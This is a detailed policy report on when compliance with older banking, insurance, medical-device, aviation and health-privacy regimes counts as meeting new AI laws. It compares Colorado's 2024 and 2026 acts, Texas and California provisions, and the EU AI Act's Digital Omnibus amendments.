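# When compliance with an older regulatory regime is accepted as adequate AI oversight

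## What it means for an older regime to stand in for AI rules

Many firms that put artificial intelligence (AI) to serious use already answer to a regulator. Banks have supervisors, makers of medical devices need permission before they sell, and aircraft designers must satisfy an aviation authority. Most of these rules predate modern AI or were written without it in mind. A legislature that passes an AI law must therefore decide whether these firms should also meet the new duties or whether their existing supervision is enough. Several legislatures have accepted existing supervision for at least some firms, but they have done so through different legal clauses that rest on different assumptions.

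### A bank with a credit model

In 2024 the Colorado General Assembly adopted *Senate Bill 24-205*, a broad law on "high-risk" AI. Lending was among the decisions it covered, if a model played a substantial part in granting or refusing the loan. A bank that scored applicants with such a machine-learning model would have had to take reasonable care against discrimination by the model, assess the model's impact every year, tell applicants that AI was in use, give reasons for a refusal and hear appeals. But the act treated a bank as "in full compliance" with all its requirements if a banking regulator examined the bank under published guidance on high-risk AI that was substantially equivalent to the act or stricter. The guidance also had to make the bank audit its AI for unlawful discrimination and mitigate any it found.

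The obvious candidate for a regime under which the bank might have qualified was the federal guidance on model risk management (MRM), the practices by which banks develop, validate, monitor and govern their quantitative models. In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 version with a new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It applies to an ordinary AI credit model but not to generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content, or to agentic AI, which takes actions through tools or other systems with limited human direction. The regulators define model risk as the "potential for adverse financial consequences". They add that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.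 When the new text was issued, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

Guidance of this kind probably could not, alone, have satisfied a clause that specified equivalent *requirements*. The bank would have had to cite other law as well, especially the federal rules against discrimination in lending, and argue that the guidance and the other law together were equivalent to the act.

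No bank ever had to make that argument, because Colorado's governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the 2024 act was due to take effect (Byte Back, 2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, has no bank clause. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it. Once it takes effect, a bank will owe the state's AI duties like any other lender, though these are much lighter than the duties in the 2024 act.

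### Four legal devices

The Colorado bank clause was an instance of *deemed compliance*, in which a legal clause counts meeting one set of rules, or merely being subject to them, as meeting another. The older rules are the clause's *reference regime*. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Napier and Dolsenhe, 2025, *Compliance Changes On Deck For Banks Under Texas AI Law*), has a plainer version. One section forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a federally insured bank counts as complying with that section if it complies with all federal and state banking laws. Nobody has to compare banking law with the AI rule, because the legislature has already decided that complying with banking law is enough. Colorado's clause left that comparison open, and the Colorado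 General Assembly put the burden of proof on anyone relying on an exemption in that part of Colorado's act, which presumably included banks.

An *exemption* puts a firm or a system outside a law altogether, so no one claims that another law is equivalent. The same Texas section exempts insurers' insurance services if the insurers are subject to statutes on unfair discrimination or unfair practices in the insurance business. An insurer need only show that those statutes cover it. In practice this may look much like the treatment of banks, but the results differ when a firm breaks the older law. A bank that breaks banking law loses its deemed compliance and the AI rule applies to it again, while an insurer that breaks insurance law stays exempt because it is still subject to that law. Lawyers do not always distinguish the two terms. *The New Colorado AI Act*, from the law firm Cooley, calls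 the old Colorado bank clause a "murky exemption".

*Substituted compliance* is a regulator's decision, usually after a comparison and with conditions, to accept compliance with another authority's rules in place of its own. The term comes from the regulation of cross-border derivatives trading. An *equivalence test* is the comparison that decides whether the reference regime does what the AI rule would have done. AI law has no exact example of substituted compliance yet, but the nearest is a mechanism that the European Union added in 2026 to its AI Act, the general EU law on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that secondary legislation can limit particular AI Act requirements where the law for a sector, such as medical devices or lifts, gives an equivalent level of protection. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* names the European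 Commission as the body that decides, so a firm gets no relief from a requirement until the Commission has found the sector's protection equivalent for that requirement.

A *presumption of conformity* is weaker than any of these. The law presumes that a firm or product meets a requirement if it has followed a specified standard or procedure, but an opponent may prove otherwise. The term comes from EU product law, where the presumption applies to products that follow an official technical standard. Colorado's 2024 act included a similar presumption. If the attorney general sued a firm for failing to take reasonable care, the court was to presume that the firm had taken it if the firm had carried out the act's detailed duties. The attorney general then had to rebut that presumption. It depended on compliance with the AI law itself, but a legislature could also attach one to compliance with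 an older regime.

Some clauses only save paperwork. Under the 2026 Colorado act, a lender may use the refusal notice that federal credit law already requires instead of sending a second one for the state, but only if the federal notice "also satisfies" the state's own requirements. The lender still owes the applicant the same information it would have given in two notices. Cooley presents the clause as a safe harbour for banks, which suggests broader relief than the text gives.

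### Three older regimes

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation oversee bank model risk management, which is meant to keep banks from losing money, misstating their accounts or making bad decisions because a model was wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve expects the current guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks check their own models, normally before first use and then throughout their use, and supervisors examine how well they do so. A credit model needs no government licence. The guidance does not cover generative and agentic systems, for which the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework in November. That framework uses the term "super intelligence" (SI), which is the agency's replacement for "artificial intelligence" and does not imply superhuman ability. The framework adds to existing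 practice and, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes, sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

Medical device law exists to keep unsafe or ineffective products away from patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) administers it in the United States. In the EU, private certifiers called notified bodies, which governments designate, examine all but the lowest-risk devices. The main check comes before sale, followed by injury reports and recalls. Most new devices that need clearance in the United States get it through *substantial equivalence*, meaning they are comparable to a device already on the market. Colorado's 2026 act exempts any medical device under FDA oversight from its AI duties.

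In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in Europe approve a design before the aircraft enters service, and approve significant changes to it later. They aim to prevent accidents caused by faulty design or failing equipment. Since nobody can test software in every situation it might be used in, they rely on *design assurance*, the practice of trusting software because its development was rigorous and traceable. Colorado's 2024 act exempted AI systems with FAA approval, and the 2026 act no longer mentions it. This makes little difference, because the law concerns decisions such as who gets a loan, which an autopilot does not make. AI and aviation law are more closely connected in the EU, where the regulation that revised the AI Act in 2026 also amended the main aviation regulation, as its full title in Cuatrecasas'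 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) shows.

### What AI laws ask for

To judge whether one of these regimes can replace an AI law, we need to know what AI laws require. The table lists seven duties that recur in them and shows the form each takes in the two Colorado acts, which are useful to compare because the same legislature wrote both within two years.

| Duty | Colorado, 2024 act (repealed) | Colorado, 2026 act (from January 2027) |
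|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification | None |
| Data quality | Developer documents how it examined data sources for suitability and bias | Developer describes the categories of training data, as far as known |
| Bias testing | Yearly review to ensure that the system is not causing discrimination | None; ordinary discrimination law still applies |
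| Notice | Notice before the decision; reasons after an adverse one | Notice before the decision; plain account of the system's role within 30 days of an adverse one |
| Human review | Appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Review by a trained person with power to override, if commercially reasonable |
| Logging and records | Assessments and related records for three years after final use | Compliance records for three years, which may include version numbers and change logs |
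| Incident reports | Report to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None to the state |

The EU AI Act goes further on some of these points. The law firm Baker McKenzie advises that makers of medical devices would have to check for gaps between device law and the AI Act on automatic logs, training data quality and human oversight. According to the National Law Review, the EU's high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for banks that use AI to assess creditworthiness.

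The two Colorado columns also show that equivalence depends on the AI law as much as on the older regime. A bank's existing controls would have needed to match all seven duties under the first act. They would have less to match under the second, and most of it concerns what the applicant learns and whether a person will review the case. A regime could do well on risk assessment without giving the applicant that information or a human review.

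### How AI systems go wrong

A duty is only worth as much as the failures it catches. Nine failure modes, or distinct ways in which a system goes wrong, come up repeatedly in banking, medicine and aviation:

- *Biased outcomes*: the system unlawfully disadvantages people of a certain race, sex, age or other protected group.
- *Unexplained decisions*: neither the firm nor the person affected can find out why the system reached its result.
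- *Loss of accuracy over time*: conditions move away from those in the training data, and errors grow although nobody has touched the system.
- *Change after approval*: an update, or continued learning, leaves a different system in use from the one that somebody checked.
- *Fabricated output*: the system produces invented facts, figures or sources that look like real ones.
- *Manipulation through inputs*: someone feeds the system data or text designed to make it misbehave.
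- *Actions beyond permission*: an agentic system does something that nobody authorised, such as making a payment.
- *Over-reliance by human users*: the person who should check the output accepts it out of habit or haste.
- *Many firms failing together*: firms share a model, a supplier or a data source, and one flaw strikes all of them at once.

Regulators and legislators already know about several of these problems. The bank regulators ask banks to watch for deteriorating performance. They also warn that several models can fail at once if they share data or assumptions, but they mean models within one bank, which is a smaller problem than many banks relying on the same supplier. Colorado's 2026 act addresses over-reliance directly. A human reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and may not "default to the system output". The act also requires developers to tell their customers about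 updates likely to affect a system's results. The OCC lists preventing unauthorised actions among the controls that its examiners should consider.

### The dispute over substitution

Supporters of substitution argue first that separate AI rules duplicate existing ones. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports that after Colorado passed its 2024 act, the financial industry complained that the act overlapped with federal consumer finance law. Assessing the same model twice costs money and may add little safety. Sector supervisors also know their industries. A bank examiner understands credit and a device reviewer understands clinical evidence, while a state attorney general's office may have to learn both. And if one authority is responsible for a product, firms know whose instructions to follow and the public knows whom to blame. Baker McKenzie argued in early 2026 that the EU should never have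 put medical devices under the AI Act, because device law can handle many AI problems through targeted guidance. The firm concedes that the AI Act deals more explicitly with bias and training data quality.

The opposing case begins with that concession. An older regime covers particular dangers, and a firm can comply with it fully while a different danger goes unexamined. Suppose the Colorado bank's model turns away creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group. The loans it makes may all be repaid on time, and the bank will probably never measure the profit it lost on the others. A validator who compares the model's predictions with actual repayments sees nothing wrong, because the rejected applicants have no repayments to compare. Fair-lending law forbids this result, but the validator examined the model under model risk management. Substitution is safe here only if someone applies the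 fair-lending rules to the model itself, with the data needed to detect the pattern.

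## How American state laws word the substitution

Colorado's 2024 act let other law substitute for its own duties in several ways besides the bank clause. Most of these other provisions were also in section 6-1-1705, and they varied considerably in how much a firm had to show and how much of the act it was then exempt from.

None of these clauses ever took effect. The Colorado General Assembly first set the 2024 act to start on 1 February 2026, then delayed it to 30 June. In April, a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the act while x.AI challenged it in court, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the act "never implemented". The clauses are still worth reading closely because they include several kinds of substitution in one statute, and the 2026 act kept some and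 dropped others.

### The 2024 act, clause by clause

Insurers had the easiest route. Under Colorado's AI act, an insurer was "in full compliance" with the whole act if it was subject to section 10-3-1104.9 of the state's statutes, which forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly through algorithms, predictive models and outside consumer data. That section was a sensible reference regime because it explicitly covers algorithms. But, as in Texas, an insurer only had to be *subject to* it, so one that the insurance commissioner had caught breaking it would still have complied with the AI act. The clause also covered firms that develop AI for insurers.

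Systems with federal approval fell outside the act altogether. The exemption reached any high-risk system that a federal agency, "such as" the FDA or the FAA, had approved, authorized, certified or cleared. Nobody had to show that the agency had looked for bias, or that a patient could get an explanation. The exemption expressly extended to people who "intentionally and substantially" modified such a system, and the clause did not make them go back to the agency first. (Device and aviation law have their own rules on modifications, but the exemption did not depend on anyone's obeying them.)

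The same clause also exempted systems that no agency had reviewed, as long as a company supervised by the Federal Housing Finance Agency, such as the mortgage financiers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had approved or developed them. Read literally, it would have exempted a bank that used Fannie Mae's software to assess mortgage applicants, at least for that use, even if the bank could not have met the much stricter bank clause.

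A neighbouring clause did require equivalence. It exempted systems that complied with a federal agency's *standards*, such as those of the federal office for health information technology, only if the standards were "substantially equivalent or more stringent" than the act. Apparently the legislature trusted an agency's decision about a particular system more than a general standard that firms apply to themselves. This has some logic, since an agency that clears a device has at least examined it, though with the questions of its own statute in mind.

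The clause covering hospitals had the most obscure wording. It exempted an organisation covered by the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal health-privacy law, if the organisation was providing AI-generated health-care recommendations that needed a health-care provider to implement them and were "not considered to be high risk". Most of the act's duties applied only to high-risk systems anyway, so on a narrow reading the clause exempted almost nothing. Read literally, though, it was far too broad because it exempted the organisation itself, and a hospital that produced any low-risk recommendations of this kind could have argued that nothing in the act applied to it.

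The terms described earlier suggest that the bank clause was the strictest of the set, but it was strict only about the regulator's rules. It required little of the bank itself, which had to be "subject to examination" under those rules but did not need to have passed an examination or even undergone one. The clause also covered the bank's affiliates and subsidiaries. Whether any existing bank guidance could have met the test is covered in the later discussion of equivalence.

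These clauses required more proof from banks than from device makers or insurers. A device maker only had to produce a clearance letter, and an insurer only had to point to its licence, if the rule covered insurers at all. A bank would have had to prove that a body of federal rules was equivalent to a state statute. The act provided no way to settle that in advance, so the bank might have learned the answer only after the attorney general sued it.

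The act also allowed a much narrower substitution outside section 6-1-1705. If a firm had assessed a system's impact to comply with another law, that assessment counted under the act as long as it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect". The firm still had to meet the act's other requirements, including the notices, the appeal and the report to the attorney general.

### What the 2026 act kept

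Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* says that the old exemptions had "created significant ambiguity" and that the amended law removes them. This is right about banks and systems that meet federal standards, whose clauses are gone, but only partly right about insurers, HIPAA organisations and medical devices. Each of these keeps a clause, and two of the three clauses are in some respects wider than before.

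The Colorado General Assembly tightened only the insurers' clause. An insurer subject to the insurance-algorithm law now counts as compliant with the AI act only "in the practice of insurance", and a separate sentence confirms that the AI act still governs its hiring. The legislature also allowed, but did not require, the insurance commissioner to make rules on what insurers must tell consumers. A homeowner who cannot afford cover at the price a model sets therefore has no right to an explanation under the AI act, and will get one under insurance law only if that law or the commissioner provides for it.

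For medical devices, the legislature replaced a list of official acts (approved, cleared and so on) with the phrase "subject to oversight" by the FDA. A device can be subject to FDA oversight even if the agency never reviewed it before sale, as with many low-risk products. The maker of such a device would have had difficulty relying on the 2024 wording but has no difficulty relying on the new wording.

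The largest change, in health care, exempts HIPAA organisations from all of the act's notice, human-review and record-keeping duties, except in decisions about employment. Their contractors are also exempt for the services they provide to those organisations. A hospital must operate from a location in Colorado to qualify. It must also give patients a general notice that it uses "advanced technologies", which it may include in its other notices about patient rights. It has to explain the AI system's role only when it uses AI to decide who gets financial assistance. In those cases it must also tell the patient how to ask for a correction or, where applicable, a human review. It may give this explanation as a general statement in advance.

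The new HIPAA exemption is narrower than the old one, as Goodwin describes it, only if the old clause is read literally, so that it would have exempted a whole hospital. Compared with the narrow reading of the old clause, the new exemption is considerably broader, and Davis Wright Tremaine is more accurate in calling HIPAA organisations "largely exempt". They remain liable under Colorado's discrimination law because the legislature did not exempt them from the act's section on liability. But a patient who never learns what part an algorithm played will find it hard to bring a discrimination case.

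### A federal notice that "also satisfies" state law

Banks lost their clause and got the much narrower provision on credit notices described earlier. It covers the notices that lenders send under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, where it applies, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and it helps only if the federal notice "also satisfies" the state's requirements. Cooley's summary omits that condition, while IRMI's commentary on what the law demands of firms that use these systems includes it. The condition matters because a notice can comply with federal law without mentioning that an automated system took part in the decision, or that the applicant may ask for a person to reconsider it. A lender that relied on Cooley's summary could send its usual letter and breach the state law.

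The attorney general has to adopt rules that clarify this, and Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, shows what the condition might mean in practice. Under the statute, an applicant who has been refused must receive:

- a plain account of the decision and of the system's part in it;
- a way to find out more about the system and the data it used;
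- an explanation of the rights to correct data and to ask for human review.

The draft accepts a federal notice if it contains the second and third of these items and goes out within thirty days. It does not mention the account of the system's role in the decision, although the statute requires the federal notice to satisfy the state's notice requirements and makes no exception for this one. The drafters may have considered the federal statement of reasons a fair substitute, but a reason such as "your credit score was too low" does not reveal whether a model made the decision alone or only advised a loan officer. If the final rules keep this approach, the regulator will have loosened a condition that the legislature wrote.

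The American Financial Services Association (2026), which represents consumer lenders, welcomed the draft's "specific content standards" for federal notices. The provision helps lenders only where federal law requires a notice. In one of the draft's examples, a bank sends an overdue credit card debt to collectors because a model has predicted that the customer will not pay. The bank sends no federal credit notice for that decision, so it owes the customer the full Colorado disclosure.

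Schools and colleges have a comparable arrangement based on the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, which lets parents and students inspect education records and ask for corrections. A school may send its AI notices through the channels it already uses under that law. It may also handle requests for human review through its existing procedures, if these give people a reasonable way to ask for reconsideration as well as correction. Without that condition, the right to correct a record would have replaced the right to ask for reconsideration, and a student refused a scholarship might only have been able to ask for a corrected transcript.

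The statute sets a date, but it is less certain when the state will begin to enforce any of this. The attorney general and x.AI jointly requested the April court order, which also covers the replacement law. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the order bars enforcement for violations that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on x.AI's request for an injunction. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* nevertheless keeps to 1 January 2027, as does a revised draft of the rules from 6 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that firms have only the attorney general's assurance that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules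 Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, banking and technology groups told a hearing on 26 October that the rules might conflict with existing laws, the same argument made earlier for the bank clause but now applied to the details of a notice.

### Four firms under both acts

The table compares what the 2024 act, had it taken effect, would have required of four hypothetical organizations with what the 2026 act will require of them. A bank scores loan applicants with a model, an insurer uses another to price home insurance, and a hospital uses a third to choose which patients get a place in an extra-care programme. A manufacturer sells hospitals an FDA-cleared program that reads scans and recommends treatment. All four have also bought the same AI tool to rank job applicants.

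| Firm | Main system, 2024 act | Main system, 2026 act | Hiring tool, 2024 act | Hiring tool, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Compliant only if bank rules are equivalent | All duties; a federal notice may double as the state's | Compliant only if bank rules are equivalent | All duties |
| Insurer | Compliant | Compliant | Compliant | All duties |
| Hospital | All duties, on the narrow reading of the HIPAA clause | Exempt, apart from a general notice | All duties, on the narrow reading | All duties |
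| Device maker | Exempt | Exempt | All duties | All duties |

The hiring tool is the same product in all four firms, with the same capacity to turn away older applicants or women, and no insurance commissioner or device reviewer has any special reason to examine it. Under the 2024 act, the insurer would have had no duties for the tool, because its status as an insurer put it in "full compliance" with the whole act. The device maker would have had all the act's duties for it, because its exemption covered only the scan reader. The bank would have been exempt only if the rules it was examined under matched the act's requirements for high-risk AI in general, and those rules would presumably have had to cover hiring.

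The 2026 act's clearest improvement is that it treats the hiring tool the same way in all four firms. It treats their main systems less evenly. A borrower who is refused a loan will be able to ask for an explanation of the model's role and, if commercially reasonable, a human review. The act offers neither to a patient whom a model leaves out of the care programme, although that decision may matter more to the patient than a loan does to the borrower.

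The scan reader's exemption also covers anyone who uses the program, so a hospital that buys it would have no duties under the AI act for using it, even without the hospital's own exemption. Neither act limits this exemption to the use the FDA considered. If the hospital began using the program's output to decide which patients to admit first, the program would still be an FDA-cleared device and the exemption, as worded, would still apply.

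### Texas: deemed compliance with a single section

The Texas clauses are narrower than Colorado's for insurers. Both are in chapter 552 of the state's code, Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), and apply only to the chapter's ban on intentional discrimination. A bank that qualifies is still bound by the rest of the chapter, including the ban on AI that deliberately encourages people to harm themselves or commit crimes.

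The ban covers only intentional discrimination, and a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for a protected group, is not enough by itself to prove intent. A lender, whether or not it is a bank, does not break this section if its model rejects too many applicants from one ethnic group without anyone intending it. The section forbids only what other state or federal law already forbids, so the discrimination it covers is still unlawful for a bank deemed compliant. Deemed compliance mostly spares the bank an additional penalty of between $80,000 and $200,000 for each violation that cannot be cured.

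The exemptions for insurers and banks are worded unevenly. Insurers are exempt only "for purposes of providing insurance services", so their hiring tools stay within the ban, but the bank clause has no such limit. A bank that complies with all banking laws counts as complying with the section in everything it does, including hiring, although banking law contains little about how a bank picks its staff. On the other hand, the condition that a bank comply with *all* federal and state banking laws is severe if read literally, because even a late regulatory filing that has nothing to do with AI would forfeit the protection. The text doesn't distinguish trivial breaches from relevant ones, though a court might well refuse to read it so strictly.

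### California: deemed compliance by designation

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer may then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. The developer counts as compliant only to the extent that it meets those rules, and failing to meet them violates the California act. If the federal rules are no longer equivalent, the office must revoke the designation.

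This fills several gaps in Colorado's 2024 bank clause. A named agency decides in advance whether the federal rules are equivalent, so the developer doesn't have to guess. The substitution depends on the developer's own conduct as well as the quality of the federal rules. It covers only incident reports, so the developer must still meet the act's other duties, such as publishing its safety framework.

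### Entity, system or obligation

These statutes use three designs, each of which can be written as deemed compliance or as an exemption. A legislature can attach the relief to an *entity*, so that a firm's status determines its duties for all or most of its AI, as Colorado did for insurers. It can attach the relief to a *system*, as with devices under FDA oversight. Or it can attach the relief to a single *obligation*, so that one notice, assessment or report counts in place of another, as with the credit notice. The Texas bank clause is a mixture, since a firm qualifies by being a bank in good standing but is relieved of only one prohibition.

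Deeming a whole firm compliant leaves the largest gap, because the firm's status is not evidence about any particular system it uses, and the firm can go on adding systems after the legislature has granted the relief. If a Colorado hospital replaces its care-programme model next year with one that works quite differently, the new model is exempt on its first day without anyone having to decide that it should be. Deeming a single system compliant at least begins with a product that falls under an agency's authority, and often one that the agency has examined. The gap is whatever the agency did not examine, and it widens if the product changes or if people put it to another use. When the relief covers a single obligation, the consumer loses only that one protection if the legislature is wrong about equivalence. The rest of the AI law still applies, including the regulator's power to ask questions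 under it.

A legislature can narrow the gap in an entity clause by adding conditions, though these can make the clause harder to apply. Colorado's bank clause left hardly any gap on paper, because the bank rules had to match the act and include audits for discrimination, but a bank could not have known whether it qualified. The insurers' clause was far easier to apply because it tested only the insurer's legal status. Firms have a legitimate interest in that kind of certainty. Deeming by obligation also gives them little of it, as lenders are finding now that they are comparing their federal letters with Colorado's draft rules. California's approach of having an agency make the comparison once for everybody seems better, though it depends on the agency having the staff and the will to do it.

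A simpler repair is to limit the relief to the activity that the older regulator supervises. Colorado did this for insurers in 2026 with the words "in the practice of insurance", which closed the gap that the hiring tool exposed. This works only if the older regime has relevant rules for the activity that remains. Colorado's insurance law does, since it was written to address algorithms and discrimination. HIPAA has few such rules. It protects the privacy and security of health records and lets patients see and ask to correct them, but it does not require anyone to test whether a model chooses the right patients, or require a person to reconsider the choice. Its covered entities include health insurers as well as hospitals, so the exemption also reaches a health plan's algorithm that refuses to pay for a treatment. Of all the clauses in the two Colorado acts that will be in force, the HIPAA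 exemption is the one where the older law has least to do with the duties it displaces.

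## How the EU AI Act divides the work with product and banking law

Colorado exempted its hospitals on the basis of a law that has little to do with algorithms. The European Union also relies on older regimes, but its AI Act more often keeps its own requirements and has the existing assessors or supervisors apply them. How much of the act a firm must meet depends on its sector. Makers of medical devices must meet most of it, banks must meet most of it with some relief on procedures, and aircraft makers are directly subject to almost none of it. These divisions changed in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act.

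### The two lists in Annex I

The act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under an EU product law listed in Annex I, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. Software for detecting tumours in scans will normally meet both of these conditions.

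The Omnibus narrowed this route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The high-risk rules would probably no longer cover a system that shortens the wait for a lift, but they would still cover one that stops the doors closing on a passenger.

How a product is assessed depends on which section of Annex I lists the product's law. *Section A* now lists eleven laws, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices. The maker of a Section A product follows the *conformity assessment* in its sector's law, which is the procedure for showing before sale that a product meets legal requirements. That assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight,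 and accuracy and security. The maker may add the AI evidence to the files it already keeps for the product, so in principle it prepares one set of papers for one assessor.

The AI Act allows that assessor, a notified body, to see the data used to train and test the system and, if other means of checking fail, the model itself. The Digital Omnibus on AI added an examination of the maker's quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and supervising the product. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the act's full text with the changes marked.

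A body used to certifying pacemakers may know little about machine learning. Under the Omnibus, an existing notified body may assess the AI requirements only if an authority has already checked its independence and its competence for the task. It must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028 and state which kinds of AI it can assess, with separate codes for image-processing systems, generative AI and emerging technologies, including agentic AI.

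*Section B* covers civil aviation, cars, tractors, trains, ships' equipment and, since July 2026, machinery. Almost none of the act applies to high-risk AI in these products. The exceptions are the rule that classifies the system, some provisions on testing and the act's final articles. Several of those final articles require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes rules under the sector's own law. The Omnibus added the same instruction to seven more articles of the main aviation regulation, and the EU's aviation agency has begun to write rules on this basis.

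The Commission has to take the AI Act's requirements into account, but it may depart from them for reasons particular to the sector. The aviation provisions also set no deadline for the Commission to act. Until it does, sector law is the only source of duties for the AI in an aircraft, and nobody has found that law equivalent to the AI Act. In this report's terms, Section B is therefore an exemption, with a commitment to consider the Act's requirements later.

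The commitment on machinery is firmer, because the Commission *must* add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, apply by 2 August 2028, and cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list leaves out the AI Act's duties for *deployers*, the firms that use a system rather than make it. A factory that installs an AI-controlled press will therefore have to find its own obligations in workplace safety law.

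### How machinery moved and medical devices stayed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November 2025, would have amended the AI Act and the aviation regulation but not machinery law. Parliament then voted to move all of Annex I's Section A to Section B, which would have removed the act's direct requirements for medical devices, lifts, toys and everything else on the list. Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April 2026, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over Annex I delayed them. The deal they reached on 7 May moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

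The final text kept to that deal. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council agreed on 29 June, and the regulation took effect on 27 July.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The main reason was that official technical standards were late. Without them, firms get no presumption of conformity and must work out for themselves what counts as adequate training data, for example. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published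 one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Given these delays, the 2028 deadline for the machinery rules may also be missed.

The high-risk rules do not apply to a system that reaches the market before their start date unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Under a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, a single unit sold before the start date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch a scan reader in July 2028 and sell it to private clinics for years under device law alone. The same exemption covers banks' credit models in use before December 2027. Banks retrain their models often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a change of design.

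The deal did give device makers the equivalence mechanism described earlier. The Commission must adopt the first decisions under it by 2 August 2027, as delegated acts (secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block). Each decision must specify the AI systems concerned, the requirement it limits, and the conditions and scope of the limit. The mechanism covers the requirements for the system itself and most duties of makers, importers and distributors. It does not cover monitoring after sale, incident reports or the duties of deployers, so the Commission cannot waive the rules that would reveal a mistaken finding of equivalence.

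The test is loose, though, because it requires product law to give equivalent protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights", and the "or" might make equivalence on one of these enough. The Commission might find device law equivalent on training data because it protects patients' safety, even if it did less to reveal that a device works worse for one ethnic group. A second condition, that the limit must not reduce the act's overall level of protection, ought to prevent this. But "overall" could allow a gain in one area to offset a loss in another.

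### The argument over medical devices

Industry argued mainly from cost. It estimated that a typical smaller firm would face up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year, which is a serious sum for a company with one product. The figure was a forecast, because no device maker had yet had to meet the duties, and it came from an industry that stood to gain by the move. Not all spending on a second law is duplication. Writing a second risk file on the same hazards wastes money, but checking whether the training data resemble the patients the device will serve is a duplicate cost only to the extent that device law already requires the check. An estimate that does not separate these two kinds of spending cannot show how much of the total is duplication.

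Makers should be able to avoid some of the real duplication without any change to which law applies. The act already lets them cover AI risks in their existing risk and quality systems, and the Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to do this. In practice, this will depend on the notified bodies that carry out the assessments, since a maker saves no work if its notified body still insists on two files.

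The reply to industry was that device law has no AI-specific duties on data and bias. The European Parliament and Council make a broader claim in a recital, which lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency as risks that the AI Act addresses. They conclude that the act complements product law "without duplicating" it. This goes too far, because their own equivalence mechanism would have no purpose if the two laws did not overlap. The narrower point about data and bias is much stronger. Even Baker McKenzie, which wanted medical devices out of the act, concedes it. That concession deserves more weight than legislators' praise for their own law, because it weakens the firm's own case.

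The dispute continues. In December 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate reform of device law, to move medical devices to Section B. Parliament's public health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the same day the TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. That suggests the committee kept the move to Section B, though the full Parliament and the Council still have to agree. Testing companies have a financial interest in keeping these checks, which earn them fees, just as device makers have one in avoiding them.

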